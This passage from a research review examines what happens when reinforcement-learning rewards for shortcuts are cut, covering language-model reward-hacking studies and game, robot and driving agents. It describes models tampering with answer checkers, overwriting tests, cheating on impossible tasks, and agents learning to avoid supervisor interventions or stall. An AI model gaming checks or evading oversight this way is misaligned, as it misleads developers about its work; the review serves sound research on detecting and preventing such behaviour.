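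A reward of −0.25 also suppressed the shortcut when Li and colleagues used a similar method for choosing which answers to check, as expected from the arithmetic, but they ran this with only one seed. Giving detected shortcuts the same reward as failures worked better when every passing answer was checked, because fewer shortcuts went undetected and some shortcuts shared a group with real solutions. Even then, between 1 and 21 percent of answers late in training were still shortcuts across three seeds, while the negative reward removed them.

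*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tests more directly whether the size of the reward matters, though with a different kind of reward. Wang trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text environment, with a small bonus that depended on how well they predicted their next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the differences in reward came from the bonus, and dividing by the spread of the group's rewards turned those differences into large advantages. The agents ended up in situations they could predict perfectly and stopped completing tasks. Success fell to 1 percent or less with bonus coefficients of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, compared with 49.5 percent without the bonus. When Wang kept the bonus but removed the division, success returned to 51.6 percent.

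Keeping the division but dropping the groups in which every attempt failed gave 39.6 percent. Both fixes support Wang's explanation, though most of these figures come from single runs in a preprint by one independent researcher.

If a cut works because the group contains real solutions, easier training problems should help. This fits the results in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), where models trained on easier programming problems learned to use shortcuts more slowly and ended up using them less. Doubling the training from 400 to 800 steps barely changed the rate of shortcut use, so the gap was not simply a delay.

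### Continuing from the old policy or starting again

After a cut, a developer can continue training the policy that learned the shortcut or train a new one. In the softmax example, a new policy that chose each behaviour a third of the time would do much better. With the shortcut's reward at either −0.2 or +0.1, its preference for the intended task would rise at once and its preferences for the other two behaviours would fall. But a new agent rarely starts out choosing the behaviours equally often. A boat that steers at random almost never finishes a race, while one that has learned to circle a lagoon already knows how to steer. The choice is less stark for language models, because starting again usually means returning to the model from before reinforcement learning, which already has most of its abilities.

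Direct evidence is scarce. The right experiment would apply the same cut to an old policy and a new one, give both the same amount of training and repeat this over many seeds. Wang's study comes closest, and its results suggest that starting again works better. Wang took an agent that had been failing every task for 70 steps and removed the division by the spread. An agent trained without that division from the beginning had reached 51.6 percent success, but the old agent scored 0 at all 11 later checks. Gradually reducing the bonus to zero didn't rescue a collapsed agent either, even though almost no bonus was left for the last 30 or so steps. When Wang withdrew the bonus before performance began to fall, the agent reached 40.1 percent.

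Learning probably stalled because the collapsed agent never succeeded, so every attempt earned the same task reward and gave no direction for improvement. These comparisons show that correcting the incentive can come too late for learning to recover, although they involve few runs and removing the division is not the same as cutting the shortcut's reward.

Li and colleagues' results are more encouraging for continued training. All their runs began with policies that used shortcuts in about a quarter of answers, and the most successful runs eliminated the behaviour within about ten steps. However, that starting rate was far below the 94 percent in the softmax example, and the runs were too short to show whether the shortcut would return.

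A shortcut may return quickly if its reward does. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), 80 steps of training on the true reward reduced a model's use of shortcuts to 3 percent. When the exploitable reward returned, the model took 22 steps to reach sustained use of at least 25 percent, compared with 164 steps for the original model. Training on the true reward had suppressed the behaviour without removing whatever made it easy to relearn. This matters most when cutting the shortcut's reward depends on a detector that may later miss some cases.

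General research on neural networks gives an indirect reason to restart training from scratch. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents rely too heavily on their early experience, and that periodically resetting part of the network improved performance in Atari games and simulated control tasks. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that networks lose some of their ability to learn when the environment changes during training, and that several remedies developed for other settings fail in on-policy training. Neither paper tested cutting a shortcut's reward. A developer with saved checkpoints can instead return to one from before the shortcut took over, when the policy still attempted the intended task often enough to learn from it. This needs less retraining than starting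 from scratch.

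## When has a cut led agents to the intended behaviour?

In two controlled experiments, cutting the reward for a shortcut led language models to the intended behaviour. In both, the cut applied from the first step of reinforcement learning, before the policy relied on the shortcut. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of cut and tracked the true reward alongside the proxy, so it comes closest to a controlled sweep.

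### A puzzle with a checker that the model can edit

In the number game Countdown, a player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. With 6, 83, 96 and 10, for example, the player can reach 57 with 83 − 96/6 − 10. Khalifa and colleagues gave models these puzzles in two Python files. One contained the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other contained the code that checks the answer. The model returned edited versions of both files and earned a proxy reward of 1 if the returned checker accepted the returned answer. The true reward, which the model never saw, depended on whether the answer was correct for the original numbers and target.

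The shortcut is to edit the checker or the puzzle. On the example above, one trained model tried a few combinations, gave up and replaced the checker with one that always returned True. A smaller model changed the target from 57 to 175, the value of an expression it had already evaluated.

When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned the shortcut of tampering, while the others improved at the puzzles. The team then added a common preliminary stage, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers. For this they collected about 15,600 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every answer that passed its own checker, and about 1.2 percent of these had passed by tampering. That was enough to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters that had not learned to tamper when trained directly, do so during reinforcement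 learning. It still almost never tampered after the imitation stage, but after reinforcement learning it tampered in 96 percent of its answers.

Khalifa and colleagues tested remedies on this model, the most susceptible in the study. One remedy subtracted a penalty whenever an answer passed the checker without solving the original puzzle. The table below shows the rewards, excluding a small one for correct formatting. The last row applies the break-even calculation to a model that either makes an honest attempt or tampers straight away.

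| | No penalty | Penalty 0.25 | Penalty 0.50 | Penalty 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the puzzle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes only by tampering | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Fails the check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate above which an honest attempt pays more | none | 75% | 50% | 25% |

All three penalties brought tampering below 20 percent, and larger penalties worked better. The true reward recovered and kept improving throughout training, so the model was solving puzzles and had not just stopped passing the check.

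The effect also carried over to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues showed the model up to three tests per problem. Another language model then judged whether each solution that passed them was a shortcut, such as code that returned memorised answers. As the penalty in the puzzle training increased, the share of shortcuts among these solutions fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and from 0.14 to 0.03 on the harder LeetCodeDataset. The HumanEval share had been 0.03 before any of this training, so the best result there reversed only about two thirds of the rise to 0.38.

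### Prohibition and cleaner data

Khalifa and colleagues also tried telling the model not to tamper, without changing the rewards. A mild prompt asked it to leave the checker alone, and a strict one warned that any attempt to get around the checks would invalidate its solution. Both reduced tampering faster than the penalties did, but the true reward settled near 40 percent with the mild prompt and fell to zero with the strict one. Since the model also tampered little under the strict prompt, at least four in five of its answers must have failed the check. A developer who tracked only tampering would have chosen the strict prompt over the penalties.

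Another approach, *inoculation prompting*, adds text about the loophole to the prompt during training and removes that text afterwards. The model tampered in nearly every answer during training, but almost never after the text was removed. However, the true reward was low early in training and only partly recovered.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the tampering examples from the imitation-stage data and ran the same reinforcement learning, tampering stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. Tampering still received full reward, but the model no longer started with a tampering habit that training could amplify. In a separate test on three smaller models, the team varied the share of tampering examples in a fixed amount of imitation data. Models trained with 5 percent tampering examples were slower to start tampering than those trained with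 10 or 20 percent.

Filtering requires someone to check each example against the original task, but only once. It also helps only developers who can return to the stage before reinforcement learning, whereas a penalty can go into a run that is about to start.

### Why the penalties produced solutions

Failed attempts were not penalised, so trying was never worse than doing nothing. Trying was better than tampering only if the model succeeded often enough. It had already been trained on more than 15,000 genuine solutions, and in the filtered run it learned to solve nearly four in five puzzles. Its chance of success was probably above the 25 percent threshold on many puzzles from early on, and above 75 percent on fewer, which fits the better results from larger penalties.

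GRPO's comparison of answers within each group supports the same conclusion. Suppose two of the eight answers to a puzzle solved it, four tampered and two failed. Tampering would earn more than the group's average with a penalty of 0.25, the average with 0.50 and less with 0.75.

Reliable detection also mattered. Khalifa and colleagues used the true reward to apply the penalty, so every answer that passed only by tampering earned less. They argue that a developer could detect tampering without the true reward, because tampering here always changes a file and comparing it with the original would reveal the change. But that comparison would also flag a model that solved the puzzle and rewrote the checker anyway, and their method gave such an answer full reward.

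Even at the largest penalty, tampering still earned a higher reward than failure, so training never favoured failed answers over tampered ones. That can happen when the shortcut's reward is negative and a group contains no real solution. The disadvantage of keeping tampering above failure is that it remains the highest-reward answer on a puzzle the model cannot solve. Under all three penalties, the model therefore maximises its reward by solving what it can and tampering with the rest. If it did this and solved 78 percent of puzzles, it would tamper with the other 22 percent, which is not far above the rates that Khalifa and colleagues observed. The remaining tampering may therefore have been concentrated on the hardest puzzles, but the published rates do not separate puzzles by difficulty.

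The experiment covers one model in one small environment, where each task takes a single reply and the shortcut is easy to see. Khalifa and colleagues note that it leaves out shortcuts that a model hides or spreads over a long interaction. It also mainly tests whether penalties prevent tampering, rather than whether they stop it once a model has learned it. The same penalties might be much less effective on a policy that already tampered in 96 percent of its answers.

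### Penalties for overwriting tests

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, used a more realistic task, with 992 programming problems of medium or high difficulty. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. If the model defined its own function with that name, it replaced the real tests. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, did this in only 0.09 percent of answers at the start. After 200 steps of training without a remedy, it passed by overwriting the tests in about 79 percent of answers to new problems. In another 14 percent, it overwrote the tests even though its solution was correct.

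A correct answer earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned another 0.5. A detected shortcut lost 3 points, which left it with 0.5, the same as a correctly formatted wrong answer. This cut is deeper than any in Countdown-Code, where tampering always earned more than failure.

With a perfect detector, the penalty kept use of the shortcut at about 0 percent. The model also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole when neither could overwrite the tests. By the strictest standard available, the penalty redirected the model to the intended behaviour. This result surprised Wong, Engels and Nanda. They suggest that some of the same bad habits may develop even without a loophole to reward them, but they did not establish the cause.

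They also tried discarding detected shortcuts from the training update, which they call *screening*. With the same perfect detector, the model still used the shortcut in 0.9 percent of answers. Screening removed the reward for successful shortcuts but did not penalize them, and the model kept overwriting tests in answers that were otherwise correct.

Results became less dependable with imperfect detectors. Wong, Engels and Nanda simulated a detector with 90 percent accuracy by reversing some of the correct labels. Across three seeds, the model used the shortcut in 15 percent of answers on average, but this came mainly from one run in which the shortcut took over. They traced that failure to the expected reward. Nine shortcuts in ten earned 0.5 and the tenth earned 3.5, for an average of

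0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

which is more than the 0.5 for a wrong answer. Ignoring false alarms, an honest attempt pays more than 0.8 only if it succeeds more than 10 percent of the time. The model initially solved about 20 percent of the training problems overall, so the shortcut could remain the better choice on many of the hard ones. Even without a detector, the easier problems in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* lowered the share of runs in which the shortcut took over from 100 to 60 percent.

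Wong, Engels and Nanda calculate that a penalty of 4 points would have reduced the shortcut's expected reward to −0.1. They did not test this penalty, and they warn that a larger penalty would also do more damage when the detector flags an honest answer. Such damage already appeared with their simulated detector with 70 percent accuracy, where the model learned less about programming than with better detectors.

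A detector's accuracy alone does not predict whether its penalty will suppress the shortcut. A detector that read the model's internal activations was right only about 80 percent of the time during training, yet no run with its penalty learned the shortcut. A separate language model acting as judge was right only about half the time but caught 85 to 95 percent of shortcuts. Its penalty still gave some protection, but programming ability fell considerably. Suppressing a shortcut mainly requires detecting it, while keeping the intended behaviour depends on not penalising honest work too.

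Most of these runs ended with the shortcut either fully suppressed or used in 40 to 60 percent of answers, so an average over three seeds can differ from the result of every individual run.

Both of these penalty experiments used Qwen models, which may be an easy case. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested 26 kinds of exploit on about 750 programming problems and found that Qwen models learned shortcuts very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for some. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models were much quicker to go from using one kind of exploit to using others. Penalising known shortcuts may do less to stop such models from using other shortcuts.

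### Clipped rewards in Ms. Pac-Man

An older example from Atari games also shows agents changing their goals when a large reward shrinks, although the designers had no shortcut in mind. The original deep Q-network (DQN), which learned many Atari games with the same settings, *clipped* every reward to between −1 and 1. This kept the updates to a manageable size even though scores differ enormously between games. But it also made all rewards of 1 or more equal, so the agent learned to collect rewards often, whatever their size.

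In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts that chase her. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) report that a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost between 100 and 1,600. After clipping, both were worth 1, and the agent did not favour ghosts over pellets. The team then trained an agent on the full rewards using Pop-Art, a method that rescales the learning targets to keep the updates stable. This agent learned to hunt ghosts, and the average score rose from 2,711 to 4,964.

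If the intended behaviour is a high score, clipping hurt the agent in Ms. Pac-Man, where it cut a reward worth pursuing, but helped in Time Pilot, a shooting game. The Time Pilot agent trained on full rewards rushed to destroy a mothership, which earned many points and took it to the next level. It scored 4,870. The agent trained on clipped rewards scored 8,339 by playing more safely, ignoring the mothership and shooting at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the difference partly to discounting, because both agents looked only about a dozen seconds ahead and could not account for the danger of the next level. The mothership's large reward therefore worked like a shortcut, and clipping removed the incentive to take it.

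Neither agent became passive, since other rewards were always within easy reach. However, clipping did not improve scores in general. The agents with full rewards did at least as well as those with clipped rewards in 32 of 57 games, and their results ranged from a ninefold gain in Centipede to a loss of about 99 percent in Star Gunner. Pop-Art also changes how the agent learns, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the rewards, and the change in what the agents pursued is better evidence for the effect of clipping.

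*Graying the black box* (2016) reports another visible effect of clipping in a Pac-Man agent, involving a bonus box worth 100 points in a maze where ordinary bricks were worth 1. Later Atari agents mostly abandoned clipping. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the method that replaced it, which shrinks the gap between large and small values. This lets a designer make a reward less dominant while preserving the order of the rewards.

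### Developers' reports of less test-gaming

Developers of large commercial models also report progress in reducing shortcuts on tests. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for programming problems that have no legitimate solution. Mythos Preview used a shortcut on 37.5 percent of them, compared with 45 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt discouraged shortcuts, the rates fell to 20 percent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 percent for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, the discouraging prompt lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 percent. It seems to have had the opposite effect on Opus 4.6, whose rate rose from 24 to 31.6 percent.

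These are improvements, but they cannot be redirection in the sense of solving more tasks, because a model that avoids the shortcut on an impossible problem can only fail or admit that it is stuck. Developers should want that behaviour on impossible problems, but the same tendency could also make a model give up on hard problems that it could have solved. The comparison also involves two different models, so it does not isolate the effect of lowering a reward. A more useful report would compare the rates of genuine solutions, shortcuts and admitted failures on solvable problems before and after a single change in training.

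*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested took shortcuts, Claude models least often and Grok 4 most often. It also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests and may cheat more severely when they are stuck.

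Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool, compared models on standard software benchmarks and on stricter versions designed to prevent shortcuts such as finding known fixes. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest setting, passed about 91 percent of the tests in the standard version and 82 percent in the strict one. Newer models generally had larger gaps, though OpenAI's GPT models did not follow this pattern, and Cursor's own model had the largest gap on one benchmark. On the tasks behind Opus 4.8's gap, the model mostly failed when the shortcut was blocked. Because Cursor changed the test and not the training, the model had no chance to learn to solve those tasks without the shortcut.

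## When have agents stopped acting instead?

Agents have learned to stand still, stall or avoid their task in games, driving simulators and robot control. Few of these cases followed a cut in the reward for a shortcut the agent was already using. In most of them, the designer or the game penalised mistakes from the start of training, and the agent made fewer mistakes by doing less. A cut can create the same incentive, but these cases can't show how often it does. The closest to a direct test is an experiment with a simulated robot arm that increased the penalty for a shortcut through obstacles up to 50-fold.

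### Bombs in Pommerman

In the game Pommerman, agents move around a grid and use bombs to clear wooden obstacles and kill each other. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions, stay put or place a bomb. The bomb explodes 10 steps later, and for 2 steps its flames kill any agent they reach, including the one that placed it. *Pommerman* (2018), which presents the game as a research environment, notes that placing bombs correlates strongly with losing, although an agent has to use them well to win.

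*Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (2019) estimated that an agent acting at random on a typical starting board, where walls and wood confine each agent to its corner, has about a 40 percent chance of killing itself with each bomb it places. Its chance of surviving b bombs is therefore 0.6ᵇ, which is about 8 percent for five bombs and 0.6 percent for ten. An agent can avoid this risk by never placing a bomb, and *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this behaviour as a local optimum that agents commonly learn.

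Most of the risk comes from a lack of skill. An agent that reliably steps out of the blast can use bombs fairly safely, but it has to place bombs and survive to learn this. Escaping down a long corridor takes many steps in the same direction, and the number of random attempts needed for one success grows exponentially with the number of steps. According to *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the safest case is an open board with the agent at the centre, which suggests that training could start there.

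An agent that places no bombs can even win games, because opponents often blow themselves up and the agent then receives the reward for winning, regardless of what it was doing. Doing nothing is therefore worth more than the 0 in the earlier three-choice example, so placing bombs needs a higher success rate to be worthwhile.

In 2018, two standard algorithms, Deep Q-Learning and Proximal Policy Optimization, could not learn to play successfully against the game's scripted opponent without a shaping reward and very large batches of experience. None of these early results followed a cut in reward, and the danger of placing a bomb comes from the game itself.

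### Motion costs in walking robots

Penalties on movement can also keep a robot still while it is learning to walk. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), training minimised the difference between the robot's velocity and the commanded velocity, plus penalties for undesirable features of its motion. Early in training, the policy tended to stand still.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose that standing still incurs a penalty of 1, all of it for missing the commanded velocity. A clumsy first attempt at walking lowers the velocity penalty to 0.8 but adds a motion penalty of 0.5, for a total of 1.3. Standing still has the lower penalty, so training discourages the attempts that could have led to a good gait. If the motion penalty is weighted at 30 percent at first, the clumsy attempt totals 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95, which is slightly better than standing still. A practised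 gait might incur 0.1 for velocity and 0.4 for motion, so it remains better than standing still when the motion penalty rises to full weight.

The 2019 study applied this remedy by multiplying every cost term except the one for the main objective by a factor that started between 0 and 1 and rose during training. The factor had to start low enough to keep the robot from standing still, and it reached about 0.9 or almost 1 by the end. It also controlled the size of the disturbances in training. When a robot was learning to get up after a fall, only the cost term for body orientation kept its full weight.

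The gradual increase means that a penalty of the same size can be harmful at the start of training and harmless at the end. The small penalty for accelerating in the mountain-car task caused a similar problem. A penalty on movement caused both problems, and neither case involved an earlier shortcut.

### Cars that freeze or wait

Two recent driving simulators address passivity. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained one policy to control all the cars in traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SceneFactory*, built a simulator with more realistic vehicle physics and a penalty for idling.

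| | Cornelisse and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +1.0 | +45 |
| Collision | −0.75 | −6 |
| Leaving the road or touching its edge | −0.75 | −20 |
| Rolling over or a similar crash | not a separate term | −10 |
| After a collision | the car continues | the car's episode ends |
| Moving slower than 1 metre per second | no penalty | −0.05 per step |

Cars in the first study continue after a collision, so they can incur the penalty more than once. A car that reaches its goal earns 0.25 if it has collided once and −0.5 if it has collided twice. A car that stays where it is, on the road and out of the way, earns 0.

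In an appendix, Cornelisse and colleagues explain how this can make cars freeze. A car that drives at random is much more likely to hit something or touch the road edge than to reach its goal. It therefore receives mostly penalties early on, and its estimates of future reward become too low. Training then makes the car less likely to take actions that precede penalties, including accelerating. The car learns to stay on the road but doesn't head for the goal.

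One suggested remedy is enough exploration for cars to sometimes reach their goals early in training. Another is to remove a car when it collides, without penalty. A failed attempt then earns 0, the same as standing still, so most early updates have little effect and the first accidental arrivals stand out. But most early attempts end within 10 steps, so cars rarely experience what comes after a difficult stretch of road.

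This advice concerns a risk in training, and the final policy didn't freeze. In 10,000 unseen scenarios, cars reached the goal 99.81 percent of the time. Only 0.14 percent failed to reach the goal without colliding or leaving the road, and most frozen cars would be in that group. A policy can therefore still drive actively when trained with a collision penalty of three quarters of the goal reward.

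Zhu and colleagues added the idle penalty to keep the policy from learning to stop and wait. The simulator runs 30 steps per second, so the penalty adds up to 1.5 per second, or 75 if the agent idles for a full 50-second episode. That is far more than the penalty for a collision, although a collision also ends any chance of reaching the goal.

However, another reward can outweigh the idle penalty. A car receives up to 0.08 per step for being centred in its lane and pointing the right way, whether or not it is moving. A perfectly parked car therefore gains 0.03 per step after the penalty, or 45 over a full episode before discounting, as much as the reward for reaching the goal. Driving is still better in most cases because the car also receives 2 for every metre of progress along its route, so a 50-metre journey adds 100.

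The trained policy reached its goal 80.1 percent of the time on 64 unseen road layouts, so it had learned to drive. The idle penalty shows that the developers considered passivity a risk, but this is weaker evidence than a policy that actually stopped. In both studies, the penalties were part of the original reward and did not replace a more generous one.

### Avoiding human intervention by avoiding the task

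Ending an episode can make an agent avoid its task even if the designer adds no penalty. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studied agents that learn from simulated supervisors that can press an emergency stop. The usual method gives a reward of −1 when the supervisor intervenes and 0 otherwise.

One of their tasks was Lunar Lander, in which a small spacecraft has to land safely. In one version, the supervisor intervened whenever the lander descended too fast near the ground. A policy could avoid interventions by landing gently or by never going near the ground, and the reward did not favour landing. Agents trained only to avoid interventions stayed away from the ground.

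The outcome depends partly on how much the supervisor's behaviour reveals about the task. If the supervisor intervenes after every action that differs from an expert's, only the expert's behaviour avoids intervention. If the supervisor intervenes only in a few dangerous situations, many useless policies also avoid it. Delays make interventions less informative too. In one test, agents trained only to avoid interventions succeeded 62 percent of the time with no delay, but 1 percent of the time when the supervisor reacted 32 steps late.

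Pronovost and colleagues proposed keeping the agent close to its previous policy, which already attempted the task. The agent then succeeded 99 percent of the time, both with and without the delay. In another test, the supervisor intervened even at the expert's normal landing speeds. The agent learned to descend more slowly and to circle back for a second attempt if the first failed. A strict supervisor can therefore improve how an agent does its task, provided something else in training favours doing it.

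They also tested the effect of ending the episode separately from that of the penalty. They set the added reward to 0 at every step, including interventions, and kept the term that held the agent close to its previous policy. With no new reward to pursue, the agent should have kept behaving as before, but it learned to avoid interventions and its success rate collapsed.

The cause was how the algorithm treated the end of the episode. As in Kobayashi's trials with a physical robot, a true ending sets the future return to 0, which leaves only the reward for the last step as the training target. Suppose that the estimated future return from the next situation would have been V = 50 and γ = 0.99:

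- **With a true ending and no penalty:** the target is 0.
- **With a true ending and a penalty of 1:** the target is −1.
- **With a penalty of 1 and the future value included:** the target is −1 + 0.99 × 50 = 48.5.

Losing the future value matters far more than the penalty of 1. Pronovost and colleagues therefore recommend *truncation*, in which the episode stops but the training target still includes the value of the next situation. The explicit penalty then determines how strongly the agent avoids interventions.

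This result is consistent with the advice to remove colliding cars without a penalty, because only the lander could gain by being inactive. A parked car in Cornelisse and colleagues' simulator earns nothing by avoiding removal, since the only positive reward is for reaching the goal. The lander's training objective let it collect value for as long as the episode continued, whether or not it landed, so it gained by staying in the air.

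Of the cases here, the test with zero added reward gives the clearest evidence that a termination rule alone can cause avoidance. As with a cut to a shortcut's reward, the agent already had a working policy when the rule changed. But the interventions targeted bad flying, and the agent had not been using a rewarded shortcut.

### A robot arm that crashed every time

Ending the episode can also have the opposite effect. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal past two pillars that it could not observe. The pillars stood in roughly the same places in every episode, so the arm could learn from experience to avoid them. At least one pillar always blocked the straight line from the start to the goal.

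In preliminary runs, hitting a pillar ended the episode. Without an extra penalty for approaching the pillars, the policy eventually collided in every training episode. Hao treated this as a failure to learn and changed the rule for the main experiments.

The reward may explain why the arm didn't become cautious. At each step, the arm receives a penalty equal to its distance from the goal in metres plus 0.05. At 0.3 metres the penalty is 0.35, more than the 0.2 for a collision. If the preliminary runs used these values, an arm that had not yet learned to reach the goal could reduce its total penalty by crashing early, much like the pendulum controllers that learned to fall. A simpler explanation is that the reward for moving closer to the goal may have led the arm straight into a pillar, ending the episode before it could discover the bonus of 5 for arriving. The preliminary runs don't show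 which explanation is correct.

In the main experiments, the arm could take a shortcut to the goal through a pillar, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside. Hao tested larger penalties of 5 and 10 on newly trained policies. Of these cases, this is the closest to a controlled cut in a shortcut's reward. The last column below is what remains after subtracting the other two outcomes.

| Penalty per step inside a pillar | Training runs | Reached the goal without colliding | Collided | Neither |
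|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 92.5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 10 | 90.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% |

The larger penalty removed most collisions, but the arm didn't reach the goal safely any more often. Instead, more episodes ran out of time without a collision. This could be a partial shift to passivity, though the arm may have been wandering or taking too long a detour. A single bad run could also explain the difference, since one policy in ten almost never reaching the goal would be enough. With a penalty of 5, half the size, the arm reached the goal safely in 94.8 percent of episodes, so there was no sign of the problem.

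Hao preferred the extra penalty for coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar. At a weight of 1.5, it eliminated collisions with pillars of the original size, and 94.3 percent of episodes ended safely at the goal. In the other 5.7 percent, the agent neither collided nor reached the goal, mostly when the goal was at the far edge of the area. Doubling the weight to 3 prevented 3 of 10 policies from learning to reach the goal. When Hao made the pillars much wider than in training, 89.4 percent of episodes were still safe and successful, compared with 9.5 percent without the penalty. A designer may accept a few more failures to reach the goal in exchange for that margin of safety.

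### Stalling in Slay the Spire 2

In the card game Slay the Spire 2, a player fights enemies by playing cards that attack or defend, and the enemies attack when the player ends the turn. *Reward Shaping* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes three versions of the reward for an agent trained on these fights. It is one person's account of a few short training runs, but it gives values for two of the versions and shows an agent that stalled.

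The first version of the reward gave 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing in between. The agent won so rarely that it learned almost nothing. The second version penalised the agent in proportion to the health it lost and gave a small reward for each enemy killed. The agent's win rate rose to 40–50 percent, but fights that a reasonable player finishes in 5 or 6 turns now lasted more than 40. The agent played every card in its hand, including useless ones, to delay the end of the turn and the attack that followed. Playing extra cards makes each turn longer but doesn't explain why there were more turns, so the agent was probably also defending when it should have attacked. It took less damage per turn than a normal player but often lost anyway, because harmful effects built up over the long fights.

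The developer noticed the problem in the graph of episode length, not in the win rate, which was rising and looked like progress. The third version added a penalty of 0.01 for every turn. It also subtracted twice the fraction of maximum health lost at each step, gave between 1 and 2 for a win depending on the health remaining, and gave −1 for a loss. Fights then took 4 to 8 turns, and the win rate rose to 70–85 percent.

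The stalling began when the developer introduced a penalty for losing health, not after a cut in a shortcut's reward. Stalling then became a rewarded shortcut, and the turn penalty cut its reward, so the last change is a case of redirection.

The turn penalty was probably not the only reason the stalling ended. Stretching a fight from 6 turns to 40 adds only 0.34 in turn penalties. Under the third version, a winning agent forfeits the same amount of reward by losing about 11 percent of its health, because lost health lowers both the step rewards and the final reward. Stalling could still have increased the total reward in a fight the agent would win anyway, if it saved more health than that. But winning instead of losing now raised the reward by at least 2. If the second version had no reward for winning, as its description suggests, adding one may have done more to end the stalling than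 the turn penalty did.

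## When do game-playing agents start to seek draws?

In many games, a player has to choose between a safe draw and a risky attempt to win. Suppose that a win earns w, a draw earns d and a loss earns −l. If the attempt wins with probability p and otherwise loses, it is better than a certain draw when

pw − (1 − p)l > d

which means that

p > (d + l)/(w + l)

This is the earlier break-even formula with the draw in place of the shortcut. With rewards of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the threshold is a win probability of 1/2, so the player should take any risk that wins more often than it loses.

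Suppose an agent has learned to win in a way the designer dislikes, such as making meaningless moves until the opponent's clock runs out. The designer cuts the reward for that kind of win to 0.5, which raises the probability of winning needed to justify the attempt to 1/1.5, or 2/3. An agent with a 60 percent chance of winning this way gained 0.2 on average before the cut and loses 0.1 after it, so it should now prefer the draw.

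Whether the agent settles for the draw depends on how often it can win by playing properly. An intended win still earns 1, so the agent still needs a win probability above 1/2 for the attempt to be worthwhile. If it would win 55 percent of the time, the cut leads to redirection. If it would win 45 percent of the time, the draw is its best remaining choice, and the cut leads to passivity.

Changing the reward for a draw to −0.25 brings the threshold for the unwanted win back to 1/2, since (−0.25 + 1)/1.5 = 1/2. But the new reward applies to every draw, so it also lowers the threshold for an intended win to 0.75/2, or 37.5 percent. The agent should then give up a guaranteed draw for an intended attack that it expects to lose 60 percent of the time. No single reward for a draw keeps both thresholds at 1/2.

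Many risky attempts can also end in a draw. The same threshold then applies to the share of decisive games (those with a winner) that the attempt wins. For example, an attempt that wins 30 percent of the time, loses 20 percent and draws the rest wins 60 percent of its decisive games, so it is worth making at a threshold of 1/2 but not at 2/3.

### Why both players may prefer a draw

The cut has a second effect in *self-play*, where an agent trains against copies or past versions of itself. A win now gives 0.5, a loss −1 and a draw 0, so two equally strong players average −0.25 each in decisive games and 0 in draws.

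Both players therefore prefer a draw in positions where neither has a clear advantage. Suppose every win is of the unwanted kind and the first player would win with probability p. The first player prefers to play on if p is above 2/3, and the second if p is below 1/3. Both prefer a draw if p is between 1/3 and 2/3. There was no such range before the cut, because unless the position was exactly balanced, one player had a better than even chance of winning and so preferred to play on.

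This range matters in self-play because the opponent is usually about as strong as the agent. An agent that beats a weak scripted opponent 80 percent of the time is above a threshold of 2/3, but against its own copy it wins half of the decisive games on average. Mutual drawing can also be an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. If one player never attacks, the other loses 0.25 on average by starting an even fight.

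The incentive disappears when a draw and a decisive game give the same total, that is, when 2d = w − l. The threshold is exactly 1/2 under the same condition, so changing the draw to −0.25 removes both effects. Football leagues that award three points for a win and one for a draw create the opposite incentive. A decisive match gives out three points in total and a draw only two, and the threshold is 1/3, so in an even match both teams should want to play on.

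| Rewards for win, draw and loss | Threshold for playing on | Total from a decisive game | Total from a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0, −1 | 2/3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5, −0.25, −1 | 1/2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, −2 | 2/3 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

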